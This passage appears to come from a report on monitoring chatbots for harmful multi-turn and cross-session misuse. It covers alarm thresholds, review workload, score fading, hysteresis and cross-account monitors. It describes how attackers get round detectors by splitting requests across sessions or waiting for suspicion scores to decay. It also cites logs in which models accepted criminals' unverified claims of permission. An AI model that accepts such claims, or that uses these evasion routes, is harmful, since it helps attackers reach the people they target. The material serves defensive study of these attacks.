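A simple calculation links confidence and severity. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C the burden it would place on a harmless user. The response is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + H). Suppose H is 50, and C is 1 for giving a general answer and 10 for ending the chat. A general answer is then justified when p exceeds about 2%, and ending the chat when p exceeds about 17%. An alarm that is correct 7% of the time justifies the first response but not the second. If the harm were ten times as serious, ending the chat would also be justified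 above about 2%.

At turn 5 of the running example, a limited answer like TRACE's CAUTION response would work better than asking about the purpose, because either user can give a good explanation. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes prompt logs from criminals' computers in which models often accepted unverified claims of permission. An explanation alone shouldn't cancel an alarm about serious harm.

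Human review adds judgement but takes a lot of time. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, Corll's filter would raise about 1,290 alarms per 100,000 conversations. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 107 hours, or a day's work for about 13 reviewers. Most operators would have to reserve review for the highest scores and most serious subjects. Review also comes too late to protect anyone unless the filter holds the reply until the reviewer has finished.

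The right response also depends on the setting. In a tutoring system, a student may escalate from asking for hints to asking for the full solution. Mishra and colleagues suggest asking to see the student's own attempt, which suits that problem much better than a block. They also propose recording which signals contributed to each response, without revealing thresholds that would help an attacker.

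### When a score should fade or reset

If a score never falls, one odd message can keep a harmless user under suspicion for the rest of a long chat, but if it falls too quickly, an attacker can simply wait for it to drop. If a detector multiplies old evidence by 0.9 at every turn, about half remains after seven turns and 1.5% after 40. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a person mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45, by which time a detector with a short memory would have lost the connection.

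It makes sense to treat suspicion and disclosed information differently. A pushy tone or a repeated question is weaker evidence of the user's aims after 20 ordinary turns, so that part of the score can fade. But the user still knows the colleague's neighbourhood, so a record of what the chatbot has disclosed should last for the whole conversation, even if the topic changes.

Mishra and colleagues also recommend hysteresis, using a stricter condition to end an alert than to start one. A detector might begin stricter checks at a risk score of 0.6 and end them only after three turns in a row below 0.4. With a single threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.61, 0.58 and 0.62 would switch the checks on, off and on again. A full reset is safest when it depends on something outside the conversation, such as a reviewer's decision. An operator who changes the rate of fading also has to set the threshold again,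 because the distribution of scores will change.

### Harm split across sessions

If the user in the running example asked each question in a separate session and combined the answers on paper, every session would look harmless. Mascellino reports that criminals do split work across sessions. *Magnet* (2026) tested nine models on two harmful scenarios and found that requests split across sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average. Splitting made little difference for some models, but it worked on enough of them to justify monitoring users or organisations as well as single chats.

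Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests. If a request is suspicious, or if a group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reviews the most relevant requests together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught cyberattacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the benefit could be smaller on a service where attacks are much rarer.

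False alarms add up across sessions as they do across turns. If each chat has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless people who use the chatbot 200 times a year will have at least one. Suspending accounts after a single alarm would therefore be a mistake. Requiring three alarms within 30 chats would reduce a harmless user's chance of suspension to about 0.3% per 30 chats, although it would be higher for people whose hobbies or jobs repeatedly set off the detector.

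Monitoring across sessions also depends on knowing which sessions belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a group of similar requests may come from one coordinated team or from several unrelated users. Three people asking about the same colleague could be stalkers sharing notes or friends planning the same party. A monitor that can't link the accounts of people working together may be unable to distinguish these cases.

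*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a user's past questions for ones that serve the same hidden goal, and presents this as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. The operator would have to store and search sensitive conversations, which raises questions about consent, access and retention. The search would still miss anything the user asked anonymously, from another account or on another company's chatbot.
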